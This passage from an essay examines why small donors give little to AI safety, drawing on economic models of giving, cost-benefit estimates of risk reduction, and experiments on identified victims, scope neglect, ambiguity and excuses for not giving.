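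So a person can care more about the cause than about the warm glow of giving and still give an amount that hardly depends on the cause's importance. This conclusion assumes that the glow depends only on the size of the gift. If people feel prouder of helping to prevent extinction than of helping to repair a church roof, their gifts could rise with the stakes. The model also doesn't explain why somebody gets a glow from one cause and not another, so on its own it can't explain why a donor picks a food bank over AI safety.

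Economists have tested the model by measuring crowding out, which is how much private gifts fall when somebody else pays more. Andreoni (1993), in *An Experimental Test of the Public-Goods Crowding-Out Hypothesis*, put students in groups of three and had each student decide how many of seven tokens to keep and how many to put in a shared fund. When he took two tokens from each student as a tax for the fund, voluntary contributions fell by 71.5% of the tax. Purely altruistic students would have cut their contributions by the full amount of the tax, as would purely self-interested students in this game.

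In *Why Do People Give?*, Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie (2014) paired each participant with a child whose home had burned. Participants could give money to buy books for that child, and the only other contributions came from the researchers. Crowding out was 97% when the researchers gave a little and 82% when they gave a lot. The estimated weight on altruism was more than twenty times the weight on warm glow.

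Among real charities, by contrast, Ribar and Wilhelm (2002) found little sign that government money displaced private gifts. *Altruistic and Joy-of-Giving Motivations in Charitable Behavior* studied 125 American relief and development organisations from 1986 to 1992, controlling for changes in need and leadership, though the grants were not randomly assigned. The paper also showed that the two kinds of result can be consistent. Altruism matters when there are few donors and each gift visibly changes the outcome, but when there are very many, the altruistic value of one more gift can shrink until only warm glow is left.

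Someone who gives $50 to AI safety, a field expected to receive $1.85 billion this year, is one of a large crowd of donors, but a donor who pays $3,000 for a particular student's project is closer to a participant in Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues' experiment, who bought books for one child. If altruism is as strong as they found, small donors should be more willing to give to a project that nobody else will pay for than to a general fund.

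### Benefits that come later

Governments usually value a future benefit less than the same benefit today, partly because money invested now would grow in the meantime and partly because people are impatient. With a discount rate r, a benefit B that arrives in t years is worth B / (1 + r)^t now. At 3% a year, $1 billion in a century is worth $52 million today, and at 7% about $1.2 million.

Discounting can make the lives of distant generations nearly worthless in a calculation. Many philosophers, and some economists, reject discounting for impatience when lives are at stake. Frank Ramsey, a founder of the theory of saving, called it "ethically indefensible" in 1928. Those who reject it can still discount money because it can be invested, and they can give less weight to the distant future because humanity may not survive to see it.

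The dispute over discount rates matters less if the danger is near. A 7% rate cuts the present value of a benefit ten years away by about half, and Shulman and Thornley's package still passes a cost-benefit test at that rate. Someone who thinks AI could cause a catastrophe by 2036 therefore cannot use ordinary discounting to justify ignoring the risk. People may be more impatient than these official rates imply, which experiments can test.

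### Unknown odds

Given one urn with 50 red and 50 black balls and another with 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions, most people would rather bet on the first, whichever colour wins. Daniel Ellsberg described this preference in 1961, and economists call it ambiguity aversion. In a common version of the theory, people judge each option by the worst odds they consider plausible.

Suppose $100 for mosquito nets saves between 0.01 and 0.02 lives, and $100 for AI safety saves between 0 and 0.1. AI safety does better at the middle of the range, but nets do better in the worst case. An ambiguity-averse donor therefore chooses nets, and will not switch without evidence that AI safety grants do at least some good.

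Ambiguity about the danger itself has the opposite effect. If the risk of catastrophe is somewhere between 1% and 10%, and a law would certainly halve it, the law removes 2.75 percentage points at the middle of the range but 5 points in the worst case. A cautious person should therefore want the law more than if the risk were known to be 5.5%. The same person could favour strict limits on AI and refuse to fund research with unpredictable results, which resembles what pollsters and fundraisers observe.

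Critics of ambiguity aversion object that it leads donors to favor causes that are easy to measure. The person whose life is at stake gains nothing from the donor's preference for well-studied odds. People may also use unknown odds as an excuse to keep their money, and economists have tested this in the laboratory.

### Pascal's mugging

In a 2009 story by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with a much larger sum. Pascal doesn't believe him, but he always maximises expected value, so he hands over the wallet once the mugger has raised the promised reward enough to outweigh his doubt. Critics see the same trick in arguments that multiply a tiny chance of preventing extinction by trillions of future lives.

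One reply is that the chance of catastrophe isn't tiny. In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, the median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. This is only a partial answer, because a particular gift can have a tiny chance of preventing even a likely catastrophe.

Shulman and Thornley's reply is better because their calculation works even if future generations count for nothing. They also accept much of the objection, since they think a policy based on the enormous value of the far future would demand extreme sacrifices from people alive now, and that voters would reject it.

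Another response is to ignore very small probabilities. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a law article about the fear that a particle accelerator could destroy the Earth, describes a conjecture by the judge Richard Posner that as the probability of death falls, the amount people will pay to avoid it falls even faster. He therefore valued each life at $50,000 for such a catastrophe. The article uses $5 million, arguing that the value of a life does not depend on how likely the person is to lose it.

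The $30 example shows the trouble with ignoring small probabilities. The whole programme cuts risk by 1 in 10,000, about the size of risk that economists study when they estimate the value of life. Each gift cuts it by 3 in 10 trillion. If all 330 million people ignore a reduction that small, they lose a programme worth $1,000 to each of them. But this argument for giving holds only if the programme does cut risk by 1 in 10,000. A donor who has to take that figure on trust has some reason to refuse, as Pascal should have refused the mugger.

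### How much should society spend?

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones starts by noting that Americans gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, when they faced a mortality risk of about 0.3%. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual GDP per person.

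Jones then models a typical person who divides income between consumption and safety for ten years, after which an AI catastrophe either happens or doesn't. In the main case:

- The risk is 1% if nobody spends anything on safety.
- Spending can remove at most half of that risk.
- Spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the removable part.
- A life is worth $10 million, or about 180 years of average consumption.
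- The discount rate is about 1% a year, and future generations count for nothing.

Jones calculated that the optimal spending is 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. He also varied his assumptions one at a time.

| Change from the main case | Optimal share of GDP |
|---|---|
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
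| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The danger comes after 5 years | 16.9% |
| The danger comes after 20 years | 10.2% |
| One future generation, as large as today's population, also counts | 29.5% |

In 10 million simulations with randomly chosen assumptions, optimal spending on reducing the risk averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about 65% of the simulations. In 33% it was zero, mostly because the risk was small and hard to reduce.

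These shares look too high for Jones's own inputs. Spending 15.8% of income for ten years costs about 1.6 years' income. Jones values a life saved at the end of the decade at about 120 years of consumption, so cutting the risk by a third of a percentage point is worth about 0.4 years, a quarter of the cost. The March 2025 version of the model appears to weigh only one of the ten years of spending against the lives saved. When all ten are counted, optimal spending is zero in the main case and about 8% of GDP a year if the risk is 5%. Jones's approach can still justify large spending, but only if the risk is higher or research is more effective than the main case assumes.

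The cost of reducing the risk is therefore crucial, and nobody has measured it. Jones's main case implies about $1.1 trillion for each cut of 1 in 10,000. Shulman and Thornley's cautious estimate implies $40 billion, for a wider set of catastrophes, and the $30 example assumes $10 billion. At $1,000 per citizen, such a cut is worth $330 billion to Americans, so it would be well worth paying for at $10 billion or $40 billion but not at $1.1 trillion.

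In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) compare a future with AI risk to one in which safety is certain. With a 3% discount rate, they find that society should be willing to pay at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid the danger, even if the risk is as low as the AI researcher Yann LeCun thinks. That is the most it would be worth paying for complete safety, which no research programme can offer.

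Even if Jones's estimates of the share of GDP to spend are much too high, spending on AI safety could still be far too low. One percent of American GDP is about $290 billion a year, more than 150 times what Manifund expects philanthropists to give to AI safety in 2026.

### What each model predicts

The theories differ about who gives and what changes their minds.

| Motive | Who gives | If the stakes rise tenfold | If a billionaire gives another $100 million |
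|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | Almost nobody, though many support a tax | Support for the tax rises, but not gifts | No change |
| Pure altruism | A few very rich people | They give more | Other donors give less |
| Warm glow | Many people, in modest sums | Almost no change | Almost no change |

Self-interest and pure altruism both fit the scarcity of small donors to AI safety, but they also imply that few ordinary people would give to hospitals, and many do. Warm glow explains the gifts to hospitals but not why so few small donors give to AI safety. Ambiguity aversion could explain the difference, since small donors have no specialists to judge the odds for them.

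The records of major donors only partly fit pure altruism. In the simple model, an altruist gives less when outside money comes in, but Coefficient Giving expects outside money to let Good Ventures give more.

Private money could also affect public funding. *Collective Choice and Voluntary Provision of Public Goods* models citizens who vote on a tax for a public good and on whether to also allow private gifts. In the model, a majority always allows the gifts, even though total funding may fall as a result.

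A fundraiser could test some of these predictions cheaply. If free riding stops people from giving, a pledge that takes their money only if a million others sign up should attract many more donors than an ordinary appeal. People who give for the warm glow should respond about equally to both. Telling people how much Moskovitz already gives should discourage pure altruists from giving and make little difference to anyone else, unless they take his support as a sign that the work is good.

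## Experiments on identified victims and large numbers

The warm-glow model does not explain why people enjoy giving to one cause more than another. Psychologists have proposed that this enjoyment depends partly on who needs help. In 1987 a child known as Baby Jessica fell into a well in Texas, and strangers sent more than $700,000. Appeals to prevent the deaths of thousands of nameless children in car accidents rarely get such a response. The economist Thomas Schelling had already described this difference between individual and statistical lives in 1968.

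Baby Jessica's case is weak evidence that a name and a face bring in donations. Television crews covered her rescue, which could also explain the donations, and most injured children have names and faces too but get nothing from strangers. To test whether identification itself makes people give, researchers have to vary it and keep everything else the same.

### The founding experiments

Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, varied only whether the recipient had already been chosen. They gave participants money, and some then lost theirs. Those who still had money could share it with someone who had lost it, whom they knew only by a number. These participants gave more if the number had already been drawn than if it had yet to be drawn. An appeal for Habitat for Humanity, a charity that builds houses for families in need, produced the same result. People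 gave more when they read that the family "has been selected" than when they read that it "will be selected", although neither group learned anything about the family.

Kogut and Ritov (2005), in *The "Identified Victim" Effect*, added names and faces. Students in Jerusalem read about one sick child or eight sick children who would die without an expensive new drug. The drug cost 1.5 million shekels (about $300,000) in total, whether it would save one child or eight. Some students also saw the children's ages, names and photographs. In two experiments the students only said how much they would give. In another they could give from the ten shekels they had just earned. Kogut and Ritov (2005), in *The singularity effect of identified victims in separate and joint evaluations*, repeated the design with students who had earned 20 shekels. These were the average gifts, in shekels:

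| Type of gift | Students | One child, identified | One child, unidentified | Eight children, identified | Eight children, unidentified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated | 247 | 83.9 | 47.2 | 43.5 | 44.1 |
| Stated | 112 | 52.9 | 36.1 | 29.9 | 45.4 |
| Real, from 10 shekels | 78 | 6.4 | not tested | 3.2 | not tested |
| Real, from 20 shekels | 153 | 10.7 | 6.6 | 5.0 | 8.2 |

(Some of the 247 students saw only the children's ages, or their ages and names. The table leaves out their answers.)

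Showing names and photographs raised donations to a single child but not to a group. A group of eight identified children received about half as much in actual donations as one identified child, even though the same sum would have saved all eight.

Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006), in *Sympathy and callousness*, compared how much people gave in response to one child's story and in response to statistics. They paid 121 people at an American university $5 to fill in a survey about technology, then handed them a letter inviting them to donate some of the money to Save the Children. One version had a photograph of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl from Mali who faced severe hunger. The other gave figures on food shortages in Africa, such as the 11 million people in Ethiopia who needed food aid. People gave an average of $2.83 after reading about Rokia and $1.17 after reading the figures.

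Other participants first read a short lesson explaining that people react more strongly to specific victims than to statistics. Those who then read about Rokia gave $1.36, and those who read the figures gave $1.26, so the lesson made people less generous to her and no more generous to the millions. In another experiment, with 159 people, participants gave $2.38 when the letter described only Rokia and $1.43 when it also included the statistics. In a third, with 165 people, those who had just answered questions about their feelings gave Rokia $2.34, and those who had just done arithmetic gave her $1.19.

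The effects were large, with the letter about Rokia raising more than the letter with statistics by about d = 0.9. But only about 30 people read each version, and in a study that small a difference has to be about d = 0.5 to be statistically significant. If the true effect were d = 0.1, every significant result would overstate it at least fivefold. If journals also published mostly significant results, the effect would look large and consistent to readers even though it was small.

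### Later tests

Lee and Feeley pooled 41 studies in a 2016 meta-analysis and found an average correlation of r = 0.05, which corresponds to an effect size of d = 0.1. In the letter experiment, an effect of that size would have raised the average donation by about 19 cents instead of $1.66. The effect appeared mainly with a single victim, especially a photographed child who was poor and not to blame for the poverty.

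Hart, Lane and Chinn (2018), in *The elusive power of the individual victim*, noticed that Rokia's letter differed from the statistical one in several ways. It had a photograph, told a story about a child and explained how the money would help, while the other used bullet points to describe whole populations, including adults. They therefore wrote two appeals that were identical except that one named Rokia and the other referred to girls across Kenya, and they combined each with a photograph, a map or no image. They asked 1,085 Americans how much of a $50 prize they would donate if they won it. Neither the name nor the picture made a difference.

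In Hart and colleagues' other experiment, 924 Americans read about one struggling mother, five mothers, millions of mothers, or one mother together with the millions. Again the amounts did not differ reliably. The researchers noted that studies of this size would probably miss an effect as small as Lee and Feeley's average. A study needs about 1,600 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.1.

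Maier, Wong and Feldman repeated the Rokia experiments and found no sign of the effect. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists theirs as the only replication and marks it as failed. Maier, Wong and Feldman also reanalysed the studies Lee and Feeley had collected, using a method that tries to correct for unpublished failures, and the average effect fell to r = 0.002. One of the largest of those studies, with 12,802 participants, found r = 0.004.

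Replication Index's *Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth* argues that this correction can pull real effects towards zero, because it averages the estimates of several models, including one that assumes no effect. For example, if it gives 90% of the weight to the no-effect model and 10% to a model in which r is 0.05, it reports r = 0.005, which matches neither model.

Kogut and Ritov's results have not replicated well either. In a 2024 replication, 1,835 Americans read about one sick child or eight and imagined they had $5 to give. They offered about $3 on average, whether there was one child or eight and whether or not they saw names and faces. Many people chose the full $5, which could have hidden a small difference. People did offer less to children with Russian names than to children with American names (d = 0.24). Kogut and Ritov suspected that identification only helps victims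 from the donor's own group, but people offered no more to American children with names and photographs than to anonymous children.

The most thorough recent test is *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* (Moche, Karlsson and Västfjäll, 2024), which reports five studies of hypothetical donations with 7,996 people. In the first three, people read a request for Christmas presents for 20 poor children at a kindergarten. Adding a photograph of one girl, with or without a short story about her, did not reliably change how much people said they would give. The researchers then asked some people to imagine the child on Christmas Day without a present, and to describe how she looked and felt. This increased people's distress but not the amount they said they would give.

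In the fourth study, people read either a letter from the parents of a girl who had died of cancer or a description of a hospital's work on childhood cancer. Both versions asked for money for 20 children at the hospital. The letter upset people more, but those who read it offered $56, compared with $71 from those who read the description. No gift could help the girl, which may explain the difference.

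The average effect of identifying a victim on giving is therefore probably between zero and d = 0.1, though some appeals may do better. A direct-mail trial that Hart and colleagues cite also found no difference between an identified victim and statistics, so the weak results aren't limited to online volunteers making hypothetical donations.

### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

The best-known evidence for scope neglect comes from a survey by William Desvousges and colleagues, published in the early 1990s. People read that migrating birds were drowning in uncovered oil ponds, and said how much they would pay for nets to cover the ponds. One group read that 2,000 birds died each year, another 20,000 and a third 200,000. The groups' average answers were $80, $78 and $88, respectively.

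The survey was part of a legal fight. After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, officials wanted to use surveys like this to work out how much the company should pay for damage to nature. Exxon funded the bird study, whose results suggested that such surveys could not measure the size of a harm. Economists including Richard Carson and Michael Hanemann, who had worked on Alaska's own damage estimate, objected that the people surveyed had also read what share of all the birds was dying. The shares were "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%", and someone thinking in proportions would see little difference between them. Critics also thought short questionnaires in shopping malls were a poor way to find out what people value.

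Carson later reviewed 35 comparisons of this kind and found that in the great majority, people would pay more when the benefit was larger. This shows that scope neglect is rarely total, but not that people respond in proportion. Someone who would pay $80 for 2,000 birds and $120 for 200,000 would pay more for the larger group but far less per bird. Kogut and Ritov cite a study in which people would not pay significantly more to save ten times as many human lives, and another in which they would pay more to protect the turtles on the Mexican coast than to protect all the reptiles there, including the turtles.

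Compassion fade is the stronger claim that people give less as the number of victims rises. Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues (2014), in *Compassion Fade*, found that feelings and donations could begin to decline when a second child was added. The decline disappeared when they presented the children as a unit, such as a family. A later meta-analysis, *Helping one or helping many?*, pooled 95 samples with 13,259 people and found that larger groups of victims received less help. If successful experiments were more likely to be published, its average effect is too high, as Lee and Feeley's may be.

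The failed replications described above found scope neglect but no compassion fade. Americans offered about the same for eight sick children as for one, and about the same for millions of mothers as for a single mother. Someone who valued the children's lives equally would think it better to save eight than one for the same amount. Scope neglect therefore has much better support than the identifiable victim effect or compassion fade.

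### Seeing the options side by side

People do respond to numbers when they can compare appeals. In another of Kogut and Ritov's experiments with real money, students who read only about one identified child gave 9.5 shekels on average, and those who read only about a group of seven gave 5.6. A further 62 students saw both appeals on the same page and could give to only one. They gave an average of 5.3 shekels to the group and 2.3 to the single child.

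Kogut and Ritov's explanation is that a number is hard to judge on its own. Few people know whether seven sick children is a lot, but anyone can see that seven is more than one. Comparing the two appeals did not make people more generous overall, though. Students who had to choose between them gave 7.6 shekels in total, less than the 9.5 that others gave to one child considered alone. Students who could split their money between the two appeals gave 5.5.

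This difference could help explain why major donors and mass donors behave so differently. The staff of Coefficient Giving compare causes for a living, so they can weigh the size of an AI catastrophe against malaria deaths. A member of the public usually sees one appeal at a time. But the experiments compared one child with seven, and people may not respond the same way when comparing a hungry child with all of humanity.

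Unit asking is a way to bring the comparison into a single appeal. Christopher Hsee and colleagues, who invented it, first asked people how much they would give to help one child, and then how much they would give to help all 20. Moche and colleagues tested it in their kindergarten and hospital studies. These are the average amounts people said they would give to the 20 children:

| Appeal | Asked only about 20 children | Asked about one child first |
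|---|---|---|
| Kindergarten, first study | $47 | $90 |
| Kindergarten, second study | $55 | $106 |
| Hospital | $42 | $79 |

Offers almost doubled each time, a far larger and steadier change than any photograph produced. This may be because people who have offered $10 for one child feel inconsistent offering $10 for 20. They may also use their first answer as a starting point for the second. Either way, they are still far from valuing 20 children 20 times as much as one. The gifts were also hypothetical, which makes it easier to be consistent.

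### Image, sympathy and impact

Researchers mainly point to vividness, sympathy and perceived impact to explain why identifying a victim or changing the number of victims might affect giving. A single person is easy to picture, and a clear picture may produce sympathy, which may lead to a gift. Perceived impact is whether the donor thinks the money will make a difference. A gift that helps the only child in need solves the whole problem, but a gift that helps one child among millions can seem insignificant.

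Dickert, Kleber and colleagues (2016), in *Mental Imagery, Impact, and Affect*, tried to separate these mechanisms in two experiments with 168 people each. They expected identifying victims to affect giving through mental images and sympathy, and the number of victims to affect it through perceived impact and the regret people expected to feel if they refused. In the first experiment, with hypothetical gifts, people who saw names and photographs of hungry African children had a clearer mental image of them. People with a clearer image felt more sympathy, and those with more sympathy offered more money. The number of children did not affect perceived impact. In the second experiment, with real gifts, statistics about other victims slightly lowered perceived impact, which went with less expected regret and smaller gifts. Sympathy no longer predicted how much people gave.

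Each experiment thus supported half of the theory. Dickert and colleagues measured sympathy, impact and regret without varying them, so their method can't show whether these affect giving. A generous person may feel more sympathy, expect more regret and give more money without any one of these causing another. Moche and colleagues tested the first mechanism better by assigning their imagery task at random. The task gave people a more vivid picture and stronger feelings, but their gifts stayed the same.

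Feelings may still matter in some circumstances. When Moche and colleagues had people rate their emotions before deciding on a gift, those people offered $60, compared with $46 otherwise, whether or not they had seen a child's photograph. Sabato and Kogut (2021), in *Happy to help—if it's not too sad*, showed 197 students sad, happy or neutral videos and then asked them for real donations. After the sad videos, students gave 5.1 shekels to an identified child and 2.9 to sick children in general. After the happy ones, they gave 4.4 to the identified child and 5.6 to sick children in general. Sabato and Kogut think that cheerful people avoid sad stories to stay cheerful. But each group had only about 33 students, and the interaction between mood and identification became statistically significant only when they combined the sad and neutral groups.

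Perceived impact has somewhat better support. In both of Dickert and colleagues' experiments, people who thought their gift would do more good gave more, and so did people who expected to regret refusing. If perceived impact is what drives giving, AI safety charities would gain little from featuring an identifiable person in their appeals and more from showing what a gift achieves, though that is hard for them.

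### How much neglect could this explain?

Long-term AI risk has no victim to photograph. In the original Rokia experiment, the letter about Rokia raised 2.4 times as much as the statistics. If a victim increased public donations to AI safety by the same ratio, they would rise from roughly $7 million a year to $17 million, which is 3% of what the major funders gave in 2025. If the effect is d = 0.1, they would rise to about $8 million, and if Maier and colleagues are right, they would hardly change.

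This calculation covers only a victim's effect on people who are already reading an appeal. Outside experiments, a victim may matter more by attracting attention than by persuading those readers. The news brought Baby Jessica's story to millions of people. A permanent loss of human control over AI has no such story, although campaigners can tell the stories of named people harmed by chatbots. Laboratory experiments cannot measure this effect on attention, because researchers give every participant the appeal.

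The experiments also concern people who are already ill or hungry. Small and Loewenstein's are the closest to AI risk, since they asked some participants to help a person or family not yet chosen. But someone who thinks an AI catastrophe could happen within a few years can easily picture possible victims, including their own children. That person is less like a donor reading about strangers in Ethiopia, and nobody in these experiments was in that position.

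If willingness to pay rises with the number of human victims as slowly as it did with the number of birds, someone who would pay $20 to prevent a disaster that kills a million people would pay about $24 to prevent one that kills all 8 billion. This scope neglect explains why AI safety receives no more than other causes, but not why it receives so much less, because a donor who ignores numbers should be as willing to give to AI safety as to the local hospital. Compassion fade, in which concern falls as the number of victims grows, could explain a shortfall, but the evidence for it is weaker.

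People respond more strongly to saving a large share of a group than a small share, which could even favour AI safety, because preventing extinction saves all of humanity. Donors may find that impressive if they think about the whole project, but they will see a tiny contribution if they think about what $50 adds to it.

Climate work is a better comparison than asteroid defence, which has no named victim either but is funded by taxes rather than individual donors. Climate work attracts far more philanthropic money than AI safety, even though nobody can name most of the people whom climate change will harm. The lack of a named victim is therefore unlikely to be the main reason AI safety gets so little, although the climate total includes large foundations and so is weaker evidence about small donors. Climate campaigners can also feature people whose homes have flooded, but focusing on a single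 victim does not always help. In an earlier experiment by Hart, readers of a news story about one threatened polar bear were no more willing to save energy at home than readers of a story about many bears, and were less supportive of climate policy.

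## Experiments on uncertain results and the choice between causes

In Kogut and Ritov's side-by-side comparisons, every child needed the same kind of help, so helping more children was clearly better. Donors usually have to compare different problems, such as hunger abroad and homelessness nearby. In *Impediments to Effective Altruism*, Berman, Barasch and colleagues (2018) gave people figures that made such comparisons easy, but many still chose the charity they liked better.

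### Charity as a matter of taste

Berman and colleagues first asked 126 people how one should choose charities and five other kinds of things. They combined the answers into a score from 1 (rely on objective measures) to 7 (rely on personal taste). Charities scored 4.9, about the same as restaurants at 4.7. Works of art scored higher, at 5.7, while mobile phones (3.9), investments (3.7) and medical treatments (3.4) scored lower.

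Another 404 people advised a fictional donor called Mary. For $100, one charity could feed five African children for a month, and another could give one homeless person in Mary's community two hours of job training. When Mary felt attached to local causes, people on average told her to give locally, even though they rated the African charity as doing more good. When she felt attached to distant causes, they told her to give to the African charity.

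In a third study, 401 people imagined having $250 either to donate to a charity or to invest in a stock. They chose from 18 options rated by a website that the researchers described as extremely accurate. The names and ratings were of the same kind in both cases, but 50% of the investors chose the top-rated stock and only 32% of the donors chose the top-rated charity. The donors did use the ratings, since only 6% would have picked the best charity by chance. They also agreed slightly more than the investors did that objective ratings were possible.

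People relied on ratings more when they were responsible for someone else's money. Berman and colleagues asked 419 people to fund one department of a medical research centre, either as a private donor or as the centre's president. Some saw ratings of how much additional funding would help patients, with arthritis at 92, heart disease at 86 and cancer at 74. Donors and presidents chose alike without ratings, but when ratings were shown, a president's odds of choosing a higher-rated department were 2.2 times a donor's. In a separate study, people judged a president who funded the lowest-rated department more harshly than a donor who did the same.

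This may partly explain the difference between major and mass donors to AI safety. Like the president, the staff of Coefficient Giving would have to justify a grant they made because a cause was close to their hearts, while someone giving $50 would not. But nearly all of the choices in these experiments were hypothetical, and the volunteers only imagined being president.

Berman and colleagues also found that people were more likely to choose the best charity when all the options served similar causes. Evidence of effectiveness may therefore help one AI safety group compete with another, but do much less to attract someone who wants to fund cancer research.

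### Mistaken beliefs and real preferences

People who choose a less effective charity may not know that it is less effective, or they may know and prefer it anyway. Caviola, Schubert and Nemirow (2020), in *The many obstacles to effective giving*, separated these explanations by giving 404 Americans six choices between two charities or ways of giving. They asked some people where they would donate and others which option was more effective. Half of each group first read why one option did more good. Answers ran from 1 (definitely the less effective option) to 7 (definitely the more effective one), with 4 meaning unsure.

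| Less effective option, then more effective option | Would donate, no explanation | Would donate, explanation | Thought more effective, no explanation | Thought more effective, explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low overhead, or high overhead with better results | 2.0 | 4.8 | 2.3 | 5.7 |
| Local health charity, or foreign one | 2.3 | 3.9 | 4.3 | 5.7 |
| Disaster relief, or recurring health problems | 2.8 | 5.4 | 3.9 | 5.8 |
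| Certain to save lives, or less certain but more lives on average | 2.2 | 4.1 | 2.8 | 5.1 |
| Splitting a gift, or giving it all to the better charity | 3.2 | 4.8 | 4.2 | 5.8 |
| One identified victim, or several unidentified ones | 3.9 | 5.2 | 6.0 | 6.1 |

Most people wrongly thought the charity with low overhead (spending on administration and fundraising) was more effective, and many changed their minds after the explanation. When the choice involved an identified victim, people already knew that the other charity did more good, but many still wanted to help the victim. Most choices involved both a mistake and a preference.

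An earlier paper by Caviola and others, *The evaluability bias in charitable giving*, suggests why overhead matters so much. People who saw one charity at a time gave more when its overhead was low, while people who compared two charities gave more to the one that achieved more per dollar. As in Kogut and Ritov's experiments, people find results hard to judge without a comparison, but they can judge overhead without one. This could hurt AI safety groups, whose main cost is salaries, although it is unclear whether donors would regard a researcher's salary as overhead or as the work itself.

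The choice between certain and uncertain results most resembles the case of AI safety. Even after the explanation, the average answer about donating was 4.1, almost exactly "unsure". In a repeat of the experiment with 199 people and a less persuasive explanation, the average rose from 3.1 to 4.3.

Caviola and colleagues treat the belief that the safer charity does more good as a misconception, but whether it is one depends on how people understood the question. Suppose one charity will certainly save 5 lives and another has a 1% chance of saving 1,000. The second saves 10 lives on average, but the first saves more 99 times out of 100. Someone who picks the first may have thought the question was about which charity will probably save more lives.

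The researchers also asked 297 Americans which charity, out of any in the world, they would give $1,000 to if the researchers supplied the money. None of the 141 people who got no further information named a charity that a panel of five experts considered highly effective. Of the 156 who first read about GiveWell and its recommendations, 40% did. The experts all belonged to the effective altruism movement, which tries to use evidence to do the most good, so "highly effective" means effective by that movement's standards. In a smaller version of this study, about half of the people who read about GiveWell did not believe the information about effectiveness.

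Another 181 people who called themselves effective altruists made the six choices in the table, and their average answer was at least 5.4 on each. In the choice involving risk, it was between 5.7 and 6.9. So some people accept uncertain results for a larger expected benefit. The movement may have taught them to think this way, or it may attract people who already did.

### Preventing harm and relieving it

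Of the six explanations in the repeat study, the one about disaster relief had the largest effect on where people would give (d = 1.28). Caviola and colleagues argue that heavy news coverage often brings relief charities more money after a disaster than they can use well, while recurring diseases get little attention. Many people seem not to have considered this.

The comparison is weak evidence about preventing a disaster that has never happened, because recurring diseases already make people ill. A more relevant 2009 study by Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared American presidential votes with federal disaster spending. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief spending but not for preparation, even though the researchers estimated that each dollar of preparation avoided about $15 of later damage.

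These were voters, not donors, and they may not have known about the preparation money. Relief arrives while a flood is in the news, but a successful flood defence produces no news. AI safety work has the same disadvantage, because a takeover that does not happen looks the same whether or not anybody paid to prevent it.

### Risk as an excuse

People may also welcome uncertainty, because it gives them a reason to keep their money. Exley (2016) tested this with 100 Stanford students in *Excusing Selfishness in Charitable Giving*. They made hundreds of choices about money for themselves or for the American Red Cross, and Exley carried out one of each student's choices, picked at random.

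She first measured how much each student valued a donation. In each of 16 choices, the student could take $10 or have the Red Cross receive a donation, which rose from $0 to $30 in steps of $2. A student who first gave up the $10 when the donation reached $16 valued the two about equally. Among the 57 students in the main analysis, the donation valued equally to $10 averaged $17.30. Of the other 43 students, 42 would not give up $10 even for a $30 donation, and one gave inconsistent answers.

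Exley then introduced lotteries. One kind gave the student a chance of winning $10. The other gave the Red Cross the same chance of receiving the donation that the student valued as much as $10, such as $16. The chances ranged from 5% to 95%, and a losing lottery paid nothing. Exley measured how much a student valued each lottery by offering rising certain amounts in its place and noting when the student switched to the certain amount.

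Students' response to risk depended on who would receive the certain amount. When it went to the same recipient as the lottery, students could not gain at the Red Cross's expense, and they treated both kinds of lottery alike. A 50% risk of getting nothing reduced the value of either by about half, and a 5% risk reduced the value of the charity lottery by 8%.

In the other cases, the students chose between money for themselves and money for the Red Cross. A 5% risk of no donation now cut the value they placed on the charity lottery by 32% on average. Based on how the same students treated risk when they had nothing to gain, a student who valued a guaranteed $16 donation at $10 should have valued a 95% chance of it at about $9.20. With the 32% reduction, the student valued it at only $6.80 and would have taken $7 in cash instead.

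Doubts about the Red Cross, or about whether the laboratory would pay it, could explain part of this result, but not how students responded to risk in a lottery for themselves. When they chose between that lottery and a certain donation, a 50% risk reduced the lottery's value by only 40%, compared with 60% for the charity lottery. In both cases, the students weighed risk in the way that favored keeping money or trying to win it for themselves.

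Another task helped to identify the students who looked for excuses. Option A paid the student $6 and option B paid $5. One option also gave the Red Cross $5 and the other gave it $1, and students could find out which was which for free. Twenty of the 100 students chose option B when they knew that option A would give the Red Cross $4 less, but took option A without looking when they could avoid knowing. In the main analysis, these twenty discounted risky donations more than generous students did.

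The main analysis covers only 57 students at one university and leaves out the least generous, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Exley also found the pattern after replacing the Red Cross with another student, though that analysis included only 29 people. Other economists later ran a similar experiment with unknown odds. People used unknown odds as an excuse not to give about as much as they used known odds, and they did so more when the cost of giving was unclear than when the benefit was.

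Donors can easily use this excuse with AI safety, because even its supporters say that a gift may achieve nothing. Exley's result explains why people keep their money, but it doesn't explain why they would give it to a food bank instead. That would require donors to use uncertainty as an excuse to support a charity they already prefer, which her experiment couldn't test because the students had only one charity to give to.

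### Splitting the gift

In *Boosting the impact of charitable giving with donation bundling and micromatching*, Caviola and Greene (2023) tried to work with people's preferences instead of changing them. They asked 895 Americans to name their favourite charity and told them about a deworming charity that experts considered roughly 100 times as effective as a typical one. Each person could donate up to $100 and keep the rest. The researchers carried out one randomly chosen person's decision, so each person had about a one-in-a-thousand chance of affecting real money.

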